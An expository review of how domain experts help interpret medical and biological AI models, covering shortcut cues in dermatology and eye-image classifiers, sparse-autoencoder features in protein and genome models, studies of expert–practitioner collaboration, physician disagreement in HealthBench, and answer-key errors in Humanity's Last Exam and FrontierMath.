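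Darker surrounding skin came second in the clinical images. It was most prominent for the competition model, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator can't separate skin tone from lighting, so the finding doesn't prove that the classifiers treat dark skin itself as a sign of cancer. DeGrave and colleagues argue that relying on either skin tone or lighting is bad for patients with dark skin, because cameras are often designed to reproduce the colours of light skin accurately.

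An altered image usually differs from its partner in several ways at once, so any one of the differences might have had no effect on the prediction. To test a single cue, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs by a fixed formula and changed nothing else. Pinker images got more benign predictions from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma, as the dermatologists' notes had indicated. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance, which has nothing to do with whether a lesion is cancer. The researchers could not reliably run the same test on most of the other cues, such as an irregular pigment network, so the evidence for those is weaker.

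The dermatologists could also only report differences they could see and describe, so they may have missed subtle changes with a large effect on a classifier. How often they noted a difference therefore does not measure how much it matters to the classifier. Scanoma agreed with them most about which image looked malignant, on both kinds of image, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with the dermatologists was no guide to a classifier's quality.

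In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and senior author, suggests that the training images might have included many melanomas on hairy skin, leading the classifier to associate hair with cancer. That would explain the clinical images in which hair moved the classifier's prediction toward malignant, but not the dermoscopic ones, where it usually had the opposite effect. One could check this by counting how many of the melanomas in each public training set are on hairy skin.

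### A panel that asks why a cue works

Dermatologists can judge whether hair is a sound reason to diagnose melanoma, but hair may predict the diagnosis because of how the photographs were collected. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), a team mostly at Google, therefore had experts from several disciplines interpret the changes. Their paper, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *eBioMedicine* in 2024.

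The study covers eight prediction tasks. Three use photographs of the outside of the eye to predict cataract, low haemoglobin and poor blood sugar control. Three use photographs of the retina to predict smoking, high blood pressure and sex. Two use chest X-rays to predict abnormality and race. Physicians can see a cataract in a photograph, so that task tested whether the method finds what it should. They don't normally judge haemoglobin levels from eye photographs, so any cue the method finds for that task might be new to them.

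The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier for the task, and continue only if its AUC is above about 0.8. If the classifier can't do the task, there is little point in explaining how it does it.
2. Train an image generator called StylEx on the same images. It has many internal settings, each of which tends to control one visible property, and its training rewards it for keeping whatever the classifier responds to.
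3. Turn each setting up and down, record how much the classifier's output changes, and keep the settings that often change it by more than 0.15. Discard any that push the output in opposite directions on different images.
4. Show the panel images in which only one of these settings has changed.

Each setting changes separately, so the panel could consider one difference at a time, whereas DeGrave and colleagues' pairs mixed several. The panel's clinician described the visible change, and the whole panel then discussed why it might help the classifier. One ophthalmologist covered all the eye images and one cardiothoracic radiologist covered the X-rays. The other members were machine learning engineers, social scientists and people who study how technology and its users affect each other.

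| Prediction | Change that raised it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes running in from the edge of the lens | Known sign |
| Smoker | Wider veins in the retina | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower small arteries in the retina | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Fainter blood vessels on the surface of the eye | Known association |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner | Probably a stand-in for sex and age |
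| Poor blood sugar control | Paler edges of the eyelids | Possibly a gland disease that is more common in diabetes |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly the type of X-ray machine |
| Black race | More visible bones | No basis for calling the difference biological |

The eyeliner result is much like the asthma one. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, who are also more likely to wear eyeliner, so eyeliner helps predict it without affecting the blood. Thicker eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female, which supports this explanation. A more direct test would compare photographs of the same people with and without eyeliner, since their haemoglobin would be the same in both.

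Explaining the darker X-rays took knowledge of how hospitals work. Patients too ill to walk to the X-ray department are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, and exposure varies more in those images. A classifier could therefore partly be detecting that a patient was too ill to get up. However, the paper contradicts itself about this cue, linking abnormality to overexposed images in the results and to underexposed ones in the abstract.

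Another cue was a thicker pale ring around the cornea, which usually comes with age. It made the classifier less likely to predict poor blood sugar control. The panel had expected the reverse, because blood sugar tends to get worse with age. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The older patients who remain in the data are therefore healthier than average, which could explain the pattern.

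The panel had most trouble with race. Studies have reported differences in bone density between racial groups, and a radiologist working alone might have accepted that explanation. The panel pointed out that race is a social category and that density can also depend on environmental exposures missing from the data. It couldn't explain why a higher collarbone made the model less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Hospital X-rays taken in bed tend to show a higher collarbone, and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates, but this would have made the prediction more likely. An explanation based on curvature of the spine also implied the opposite effect. It is reassuring that Lang and colleagues report both failures, because a panel that can choose among biological, social and technical causes could easily explain almost any result.

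These interpretations are all hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues say clearly that their method can't establish causes. They claim that the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. That is plausible for the race cues, but the study had no clinician-only panel for comparison, and an ophthalmologist could probably have worked out the eyeliner association without help. The experts couldn't describe or explain some of the changes, even when the animated images made them easy to see.

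### Features in protein and genome models

Many biology models take strings of thousands of letters as input, and biologists can't see what has changed in one the way dermatologists can see that an image has become pinker. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as ordinary language models train on text, and genome models train on DNA. To find out what these models have learned, researchers mostly look for patterns in the activations with sparse autoencoders, which others have applied to chess networks.

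Single activations are hard to interpret because each one plays a part in many concepts. MIT News gives the example of a protein model that describes a protein with 480 activations, which a sparse autoencoder spreads over about 20,000 features. The sparse autoencoder must keep most of its features inactive for any given input. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) explains that an ordinary autoencoder instead compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it.

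*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) gives the equations for a typical design. The model has 320 activations for each amino acid, and the autoencoder converts them into 10,240 features. Each feature zᵢ is a weighted sum of the activations, set to zero if the sum is negative. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

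rebuilt activations = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant and each d is a list of 320 numbers, the pattern of activations that belongs to that feature. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The penalty λ encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time. Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 4), and three features with the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations exactly with 3 of the first pattern and 4 of the second, for a total of 7, or with 5 of the third alone. The penalty is smaller for a total of 5, so the autoencoder uses only the third feature. If the model often produces activations in the ratio of 3 to 4, that pattern may correspond to something in biology.

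A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that biologists haven't thought of, which a linear probe can't. On concepts they do know, it tends to do worse than a probe, according to *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an open-source model that predicts protein structure. Sparse autoencoder features are still usually easier to interpret than raw activations. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they were easier to interpret in 42 of 55 comparisons on the genome model Evo 2.

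### Who names the features

Training produces the features as numbers without names. In most of this work, the names come from a database or a language model, so biologists contribute mainly through database entries that earlier biologists wrote.

A database can name a feature if it already lists where a concept occurs. For example, a prophage is the DNA of a virus that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. Suppose a feature is active at 80 positions, 60 of them inside prophages, and prophages cover 100 positions in total. Then 75% of the active positions are correct (the precision), and the feature finds 60% of the prophage positions (the recall). The F1 score combines the two:

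F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* ranks features of the Evo genome models by how well they classify known concepts, using scores on which 1 is a perfect match.

Evo 2 is a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The researchers found features in the model that match prophages, the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and the sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes. The 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, claims that the model "autonomously learns" such features. The 2026 journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describes representations "associated with" them. The later wording is better because the evidence for these matches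 is an F1 score, which measures only association.

*LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark from other researchers for finding prophages, later tested how well the prophage feature, number 19746, works as a detector. The feature was active in prophages and quiet elsewhere in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active only outside prophages. Its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations to find prophages. That is a good result for a feature that emerged without labels, but "prophage" describes it only approximately. The name would have seemed exact to someone who looked only at the genomes where the feature works well.

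*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) reports that the protein model ESM-2 has coherent features that can't be named from a database because they match none of its entries. The researchers used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write descriptions of these features automatically. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* describes a similar study at MIT in which Claude labelled features with names, protein families and pathways.

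Claude can describe a feature fluently even when the feature has no clear meaning, so the description needs a test. The Boltz-1 study turns each label into a prediction that could prove false. A feature labelled "binds zinc", for example, would have to be active on zinc-binding proteins that the language model hadn't seen and inactive on similar proteins that don't bind zinc. The study also notes that autoencoders produce so many features that thorough evaluation with language models is too expensive for some research groups.

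### From a feature to a biological hypothesis

When a feature for a known concept is active on a protein whose database entry doesn't mention that concept, either the feature is wrong or the entry is incomplete. Simon and Zou use such cases to suggest additions to the database. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Some of the useful features matched causes that biologists already knew. Others had no known function, and the researchers suggest that these may point to unknown mechanisms.

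Their suggestion is like a knot theorist's conjecture, but it has to be tested by experiment rather than proved. A biologist would have to change the amino acids that activate the feature, make the altered protein and measure whether it still withstands heat. Without that experiment, an unexplained feature that predicts heat resistance could be a misleading correlate, like the eyeliner. It might mark a family of proteins that happens to come from organisms in hot springs, and have no effect on stability.

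The *LAMBDA* result tests whether a feature's name is accurate on genomes that other researchers chose, and the feature could have failed. But the test compares the feature with existing concepts and labels, so it could not confirm a new biological mechanism. The Evo 2 paper also reports laboratory validation, but of DNA that the model generated to have particular patterns of accessibility (how open the DNA is to other molecules), not of a feature's meaning.

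### Does the model use what an expert can name?

A feature's name describes when the feature is active, but a feature can be active without affecting the output. The chess researchers had the same problem with linear probes. Names can also be misleading because, according to Liu, Lei and colleagues, single features in protein models often mix several concepts. An expert who sees ten examples of one concept may choose a name that leaves out the others.

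Steering is an intervention in which researchers turn a feature up or down and observe how the output changes. Simon and Zou used it to push the sequences that ESM-2 generates in a chosen direction. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered a larger version of ESM-2, which the structure predictor ESMFold uses, to control properties of the predicted structure. These results show that changing a feature can change the output in a way that fits the feature's name, but not that the model normally depends on the feature, since researchers may turn it up further than any real protein would.

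Switching features off is a better test of dependence. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) removed features at one layer in two models of gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT, and measured how all the features in later layers changed. The result is a map of how features influence each other across layers.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) mapped one layer of Geneformer completely instead of starting from selected features. Each layer's autoencoder has 4,608 features, of which 32 are active at once. The study named features by searching three databases for biological processes that were unusually common among the 50 genes most closely associated with each feature. Many of the most influential features had no name. The study concludes that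 choosing features because they have names "systematically misrepresents" how the network works.

This is strong evidence, at least for Geneformer, against inferring that the model uses a feature because an expert can name it. The features biologists recognise most easily were not the ones that dominated the network's processing. The databases may lack entries for whatever the unnamed features represent, in which case biologists could learn from those features. Or the features may do something internal to the network that has no biological meaning. The map doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

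The study also found a great deal of redundancy among features. If several features carry the same information, removing one may change little even though the network depends on that information, so a small effect does not prove that a concept is unimportant. In the clearest causal result, features in a late layer pushed the model's representation of a cell towards maturity, while those in earlier layers did not.

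Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, asked whether the features in Geneformer and scGPT represent causal relationships between genes. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched entries in five databases, so the models organise genes in ways that biologists recognise. But two genes can be active together without either controlling the other. Kendiukhov found few features that reflect which genes are controlled by a particular transcription factor (a protein that turns other genes up or down). Even an analysis that drew on several tissues found such features for only 5 of 48 transcription factors.

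A biologist reading only the names could easily have come to the opposite conclusion, because a feature named after a pathway seems to capture how the pathway works. The pneumonia models had the same limitation. They had correctly learned that asthma and survival go together, but a physician deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know what would happen without intensive care. Someone looking for a drug target needs to know what would happen if a gene were switched off, and a model that has learned only which genes are active together can't reliably predict that.

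## How do experts and machine learning practitioners work together?

The physicians explained the asthma rule at a project meeting, after the model builders had shown it to them. They would have had nothing to explain if the team had brought only accuracy figures. A few researchers have studied such exchanges directly, by interviewing the participants or watching them work.

### Comparing two understandings

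*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 people from 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. The interviewees described much of interpretability as work between people, whereas research on the subject mostly concerns one person trying to understand one model. The paper divides the people involved into three roles. Builders make the model, breakers know the field or the law well enough to find faults in the model, and consumers use its output. Domain experts are breakers, along with product managers and legal auditors. One person can have several roles. For example, a physician may help to test a model and later use it.

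Hong and colleagues describe interpretation as a comparison of mental models, which are people's ideas of how something works. One interviewee's team noticed that many users' expectations had the form "more of this should never hurt", so they built those expectations into a model as constraints. For example, a higher score on the law school admission test could never count against someone. Users could rely on that guarantee without understanding the rest of the model.

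Such a constraint is only as reliable as the expectation behind it. Another interviewee described clients' "superstitions", beliefs about their business that are mostly true but include some folk wisdom. The interviewee who used constraints treats a large loss of accuracy as a sign that the expectation may be wrong. This check is sensible, but it would have failed in the pneumonia project, where a constraint that asthma never lowers the risk of death would have made the model less accurate on the hospitals' data even though the physicians were right.

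Seventeen of the 22 interviewees described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the researchers found them through acquaintances and referrals. The study therefore mostly describes what practitioners think experts need.

### Inspectors and a risk model

*Exploring the Role of Domain Experts in Characterizing and Mitigating Machine Learning Errors* (Hoogland, Schuur and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of a planned series of meetings at the Dutch transport inspectorate. The inspectorate's data scientists had trained a model on past inspections to predict which vehicles were breaking transport law, so that inspectors could decide which to stop. The researchers were most interested in confident errors, where the model gives a very high or very low risk and is wrong. These can point to a fault in the training data, whereas an error near the borderline may just be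 a close call.

The table describes the three types of session. Some details come from *Characterization and Mitigation of High-Confidence Errors* (Hoogland, 2022), a master's thesis on the same project.

| Session | What happened | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Data scientists spent a day with four hazardous-goods inspectors. Separately, seven road inspectors listed and ranked warning signs. | The team dropped hazardous-goods violations as a target and looked for data on the warning signs. |
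| In-depth | Four inspectors said which of the available data were relevant. | The team added data on maintenance, owners and vehicle weight. |
| Analysis | Three inspectors judged eight vehicles, then saw the model's predictions and the inputs behind them. | The team added speeding and more dates for tachographs (devices that record driving time), and gave missing data a distinct code. |

Some of the warning signs were specific. For example, a foreign lorry near a flower auction on a Monday makes inspectors wonder how it got there so fast if the driver took the required rest. For visual signs, such as a sagging vehicle, the data scientists substituted measurements from road sensors that weigh passing traffic.

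The team also removed the location, month and day of inspection, because these mostly reflected where and when inspectors worked. That change came largely from the data scientists' own analysis, so the final results can't show how much the sessions contributed.

Those results are also weaker than they appear. The model's precision, the share of flagged vehicles that were in violation, fell from 0.568 to 0.521. The share of violators in the data also fell, from 0.330 to 0.235, because the team had dropped the hazardous-goods violations. Hoogland divides precision by this baseline, which gives 1.72 before and 2.22 after, and reports an improvement of 28.9%. But a lower baseline leaves more room for this ratio to rise. The share of the gap between the baseline and perfect precision that the model closes rose only from 36% to 37%. The thesis's measure of confident errors stayed at about 0.70.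 The changes may have given the model better reasons for its predictions, but they did little to improve its accuracy.

In the analysis session, the inspectors agreed with the model about all eight vehicles, although it was wrong about five of them. They gave their judgements before seeing its predictions, so these could not have swayed them. Hoogland and colleagues consider this agreement good for trust, and argue that the confident errors still indicate a real risk, since a vehicle that passes one inspection may fail the next. This argument can explain only three of the five errors, because in the other two the model predicted, and the inspectors judged, that a vehicle was compliant when it was in violation.

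The model had learned from these inspectors' own records, so it may have picked up their blind spots. Reviewing a model's confident errors with experts works best when they know something the data don't show, as the physicians did about asthma.

### Explaining what a model does badly

The inspectors could look at individual vehicles, but many experts see only a presentation of a model's overall performance. For *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven data scientists and six domain experts at a large pharmaceutical company about models that predict a number. The typical data scientist brought up performance metrics 11 times in an interview, compared with 3.5 times for the typical expert. The experts wanted to know where a score came from and when the model would fail.

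One expert said that people are often too embarrassed to admit that they don't follow a presentation. A data scientist described keeping slides of definitions at the end, to show if anyone asked. If the expert is right, some people who need the definitions won't see them because they will be too embarrassed to ask.

The researchers turned the interviews into nine guidelines for data scientists.

| Guideline | Reason |
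|---|---|
| Annotate charts with a clear story | Experts may not see what a chart is meant to show |
| Compare the model with current practice and a simple baseline | A score alone doesn't show what counts as good |
| Explain overall metrics visually | An average error seems remote from the model's use |
| Point out outliers and suggest explanations | Experts may recognise the cause |
| Describe the data and how the team processed them | Experts can tell whether the processing makes sense |
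| State the model's limitations and blind spots | Experts need to know when not to rely on it |
| Start slowly and offer to speed up | Experts' backgrounds differ |
| Provide definitions in advance or in an appendix | Terms may be new to the audience |
| Show realistic examples of use | Experts judge a model by their own goals |

Four of the experts returned about six months later to try the guidelines. Each saw a conventional presentation of two models that predict cars' fuel economy, and then a presentation about house prices that followed the guidelines. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 6.75 to examples of the new model doing worse than the old one, and 7 to a heatmap of where each model made its errors. They gave a bar chart of individual errors 2.75, because it looked almost the same for both models.

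This evidence is encouraging but weak. Everyone saw the conventional presentation first, and the two presentations used different data. The experts also rated how helpful they found each element, which doesn't show whether they understood the models better or would have made better decisions.

### Where collaboration gets stuck

Experts often know more than they can state in general terms. The hazardous-goods inspectors said they chose vehicles by experience and found it hard to say what they looked for. Watching them choose might have helped, but pandemic rules kept the data scientists out of the inspectors' cars, so they saw only the inspections that followed. The road inspectors revealed more when given concrete cases. In the analysis session, they mentioned that violators also tend to speed, which is not among the warning signs Hoogland lists from their earlier interviews, though those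 lists are incomplete.

The two groups can also use the same word differently without noticing. Suh and colleagues compared the language in their interviews and found that data scientists used "value" to mean a number, while experts used it to mean what a model was worth to them. An expert who asks about a model's value to learn whether it will save time may be given a predicted number instead.

Practitioners may decide what to model before they consult any expert. The inspectorate's data scientists had built a single model to cover every kind of violation, which gave them more training data. They then spent a day with the hazardous-goods inspectors and learned that these inspectors work separately from the others and don't need a risk model. A conversation at the start would have saved the work. One interviewee in banking told Hong and colleagues about starting projects that way, by asking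 clients to describe in their own words what drives the outcome.

Finally, experts often can't try the model themselves. One expert at the pharmaceutical company wanted to enter her own inputs during a demonstration, but the data scientists had chosen the inputs in advance. Tools for examining a model more closely also take time to learn, and a physician or inspector is unlikely to master them in one workshop. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), a study of 18 machine learning practitioners at a technology company, describes even self-reported experts in interpretability methods as "perpetual intermediates" who benefit from regular teaching.

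### Writing criteria for a language model

Language models should be more accessible to domain experts, who can instruct them in ordinary words. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that tried to use this advantage. Three developers at a university were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching, with help from experts at the university's teaching centre. One researcher joined the team for 12 weeks in summer 2025, observed about 71 hours of its work and interviewed developers and experts.

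The developers wanted an automated judge (a language model that grades another model's output) to apply the experts' standards. They first drafted criteria from online guidance but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the judge's ratings with their own and tried the chatbot.

The experts disagreed with some of the judge's ratings and reworded the criteria in response. But they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether the new wording changed its ratings, so they made only minor edits. With a quick way to test each change, they could have learned how the judge interpreted their wording.

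The experts' role also shrank for lack of time. The team asked them to rate whole conversations, but they found this tedious, and the developers took over the rating. For training data, 18 experts had chatted with a simulated instructor, producing just over 130 conversations. The developers modelled 1,000 synthetic conversations on these and trained on them without first evaluating them directly. Each decision was understandable, but together they left more of the judgement to developers, one of whom said, "We are not experts in this domain". The experts were also concerned about their knowledge becoming part of the training data.

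Other projects have involved many more experts than this small team. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 medical conversations in HealthBench, a test of language models, or almost ten per conversation. These numbers don't show how good the criteria are. Criteria for a particular conversation may be easier to write than general ones, since the physician is responding to a case.

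### Which arrangements have evidence behind them?

The arrangement with the most support in these studies is to discuss individual cases, including the model's errors, after experts have given their own judgement. The inspectorate did this and got new inputs for its model. A physician described a similar rule to Hong and colleagues, in which a person always reads a case before the computer makes its recommendation. Kramnik also described AlphaZero's games before seeing the quantitative results. These are reasonable precautions against bias, but none of the studies measured how much bias they prevented. Nor did any study compare two ways of working by how many of a model's faults each one revealed.

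Spending a day with experts has also proved useful, but in only one project. The evidence for presenting weaknesses and defining terms comes from the four experts' ratings and a report that experts at the pharmaceutical company now ask more questions. The company was a partner in the research, so the report is not independent.

Other ways of working together are mostly recommendations. Interviewees in both industry studies wanted experts to take part from the beginning. Five of the six experts at the pharmaceutical company said they would prefer interactive presentations, but the company's first attempt required them to learn new charts, controls and data all at once. The experts adopted an interactive system only after the company had matched it to what they already knew. Hong and colleagues suggest tools that let experts comment on a model's results when it suits them, but none of their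 interviewees mentioned having one.

Researchers could test these arrangements by planting a known shortcut in a model's training data. They could then randomly assign pairs of experts and practitioners to different ways of working and count how many pairs find the shortcut. The inspectorate's team had no known answer to check against, so when the inspectors agreed with the model, it was hard to tell whether they had judged well or made the same mistake as the model.

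## How far can expert judgements of a model be trusted?

Inspection records showed that the Dutch inspectors had made the same mistakes as their model, but such records usually don't exist. When a physician evaluates a chatbot's advice, the physician's opinion is the standard, so nobody may notice if it is wrong. The simplest check is to ask several experts the same question and see how often they agree. Agreement doesn't prove that they are right, but if two of them contradict each other, at least one is wrong or the question is unclear.

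### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict. Suppose two physicians read the same answers from a language model. Each approves 70% of them, and they give the same verdict on 80%. That sounds good, but two people who approved 70% at random would also agree fairly often. They would both approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

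κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two physicians, κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians rated labels that GPT-5.2 had given to 80 queries. Their scores were identical 83–87% of the time, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. They considered almost every label reasonable, so the agreement expected by chance was very high. If two judges each approve 97% of items, they would agree by chance on 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94.2% of them, so actual agreement of 94% gives a kappa just below 0. The sample had too few bad labels to show whether both physicians would recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't show that they are unreliable. A better test would include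 some labels with known faults.

### Physicians grading a chatbot

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), the medical test with criteria written by 262 physicians, also provides a lot of evidence on how far experts agree. Its 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many conversations and cover matters such as when to refer someone to emergency care. Physicians judged whether chatbot responses met these criteria so that OpenAI could compare their verdicts with those of its automated judge, GPT-4.1.

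Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed these 60,896 judgements, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases (a case is one response paired with one criterion). In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a verdict. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most often about whether a response should have asked for more context (30%). Because 77% of cases passed, chance agreement is about 65%, so kappa is roughly 0.36 if one treats every case as having two physicians.

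GPT-4.1 did about as well as the physicians. Its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme.

Disagreement between physicians limits any grader's score, since no grader can agree with both sides. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score reflects this limit, but the limit is higher than the physicians' rate of agreement with each other. An ideal grader would agree with both physicians in the 77.5% of cases where they agree, and with one of the two in the rest, so it would match an individual physician's verdict about 89% of the time. A grader that matches physicians only as often as they match each other can therefore still improve.

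Physicians also disagree about work that doesn't involve AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases.

### Why they disagreed

Consistent differences between physicians, with some stricter and others more lenient, account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

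Another 15.8% of the variation comes from the criteria, since some are harder to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to each physician's own inconsistency. This overstates disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for the response being judged. The 81.8% therefore also includes real differences between good and bad responses, which the physicians may well agree on.

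Missing information is the best clue to why graders disagreed. If a message about a fever doesn't give the patient's age, for example, one physician may picture a baby and another an adult. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. When the only uncertainty was medical (medicine has no settled answer), they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as when there was no uncertainty (13.2%).

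This suggests writing fuller cases, though the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Nobody has yet tested this by adding the missing facts to the same cases and having physicians grade them again. Real patients also leave things out, so a test made only of complete messages would not show how a chatbot handles incomplete ones.

Some of the disagreement may arise because individual experts are inconsistent in their own judgements. HealthBench can't test this because no physician judged the same case twice, but in another study, pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis in only 53% of borderline biopsies.

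### More judges, in the right field

Averaging over several judges reduces the effect of one person's inconsistency. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, provide some evidence of this. Ten physicians marked five models' answers to 200 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612, but it was 0.709 between one physician and the consensus of the others. A panel's verdict is therefore a steadier standard than one colleague's. (The best automated judge reached 0.694.)

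These physicians agreed more than those in HealthBench, probably because the questions had short factual answers and the screen displayed a reference answer. They agreed much less about how difficult each question was, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of only 0.208.

Having several judges is even more important when the task is to find faults. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists corrected X-ray reports. More than one of them changed the same sentence, or added a missing one, in only 20% of the corrections to AI-written reports and 15% of those to the original reports. Even then, their changes may have differed. Some corrections were presumably matters of style, but a study with one radiologist would have missed most of what the three found.

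Experts can also be judging cases outside their specialty without the study showing it. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients. One, a gastroenterologist, called the two options comparable in 22 of 41 scenarios, most of which had nothing to do with the digestive system. Agreement rose sharply when the researchers excluded those 22, and they concluded that this physician lacked confidence outside the specialty rather than holding a different view. They may be right, but agreement would have risen anyway, because a rating of "comparable" can't match a colleague's preference for one option.

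Letting judges say that a question is beyond their expertise would separate the two explanations. Philipp and colleagues gave physicians this option, and the physicians abstained more often on questions that seemed harder. Borgohain and Mariathas found no detectable difference in disagreement when HealthBench physicians judged cases in their own specialty, but this is a weak test because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician was assigned.

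### Wrong answers in the answer key

Expert errors do more damage when they become the official answers of a benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report that they first tried each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Reviewers with graduate degrees then gave each of the roughly 13,000 remaining questions one to three reviews in the first round.

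FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to audit 321 of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

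Ríos attributes the errors largely to the rule that models had to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong official answers. If models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the rule removes 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer appears to fail. The rule alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers later had to catch such questions, but a few minutes is not long enough to check a question designed to defeat the best models.

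The revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) adds a section on disagreement among experts. The exam makers' own check flagged 18% of the questions it covered, and would have flagged 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough. Part of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how each combined its reviewers' opinions. Even 18% is high for an exam meant to measure models against experts.

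FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. These changes affected 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4.

### What a faulty key does to conclusions

Errors in an answer key make models look worse than they are. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised all models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar. This would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same proportion. For example, if 10% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is actually right 95% of the time scores about 85.5% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 81%, so the better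 model still ranks higher. But comparisons over time can mislead, because part of the rise from a score before June 2026 to one after it may be due to the correction.

A faulty answer key can also distort conclusions about a model's character. Humanity's Last Exam measures overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 89%. If 30% of the official answers were wrong and GPT-4o had answered all of those questions correctly, its true accuracy would be about 33% and its calibration error would still be roughly 60%. GPT-4o was therefore overconfident, but it is uncertain by how much.

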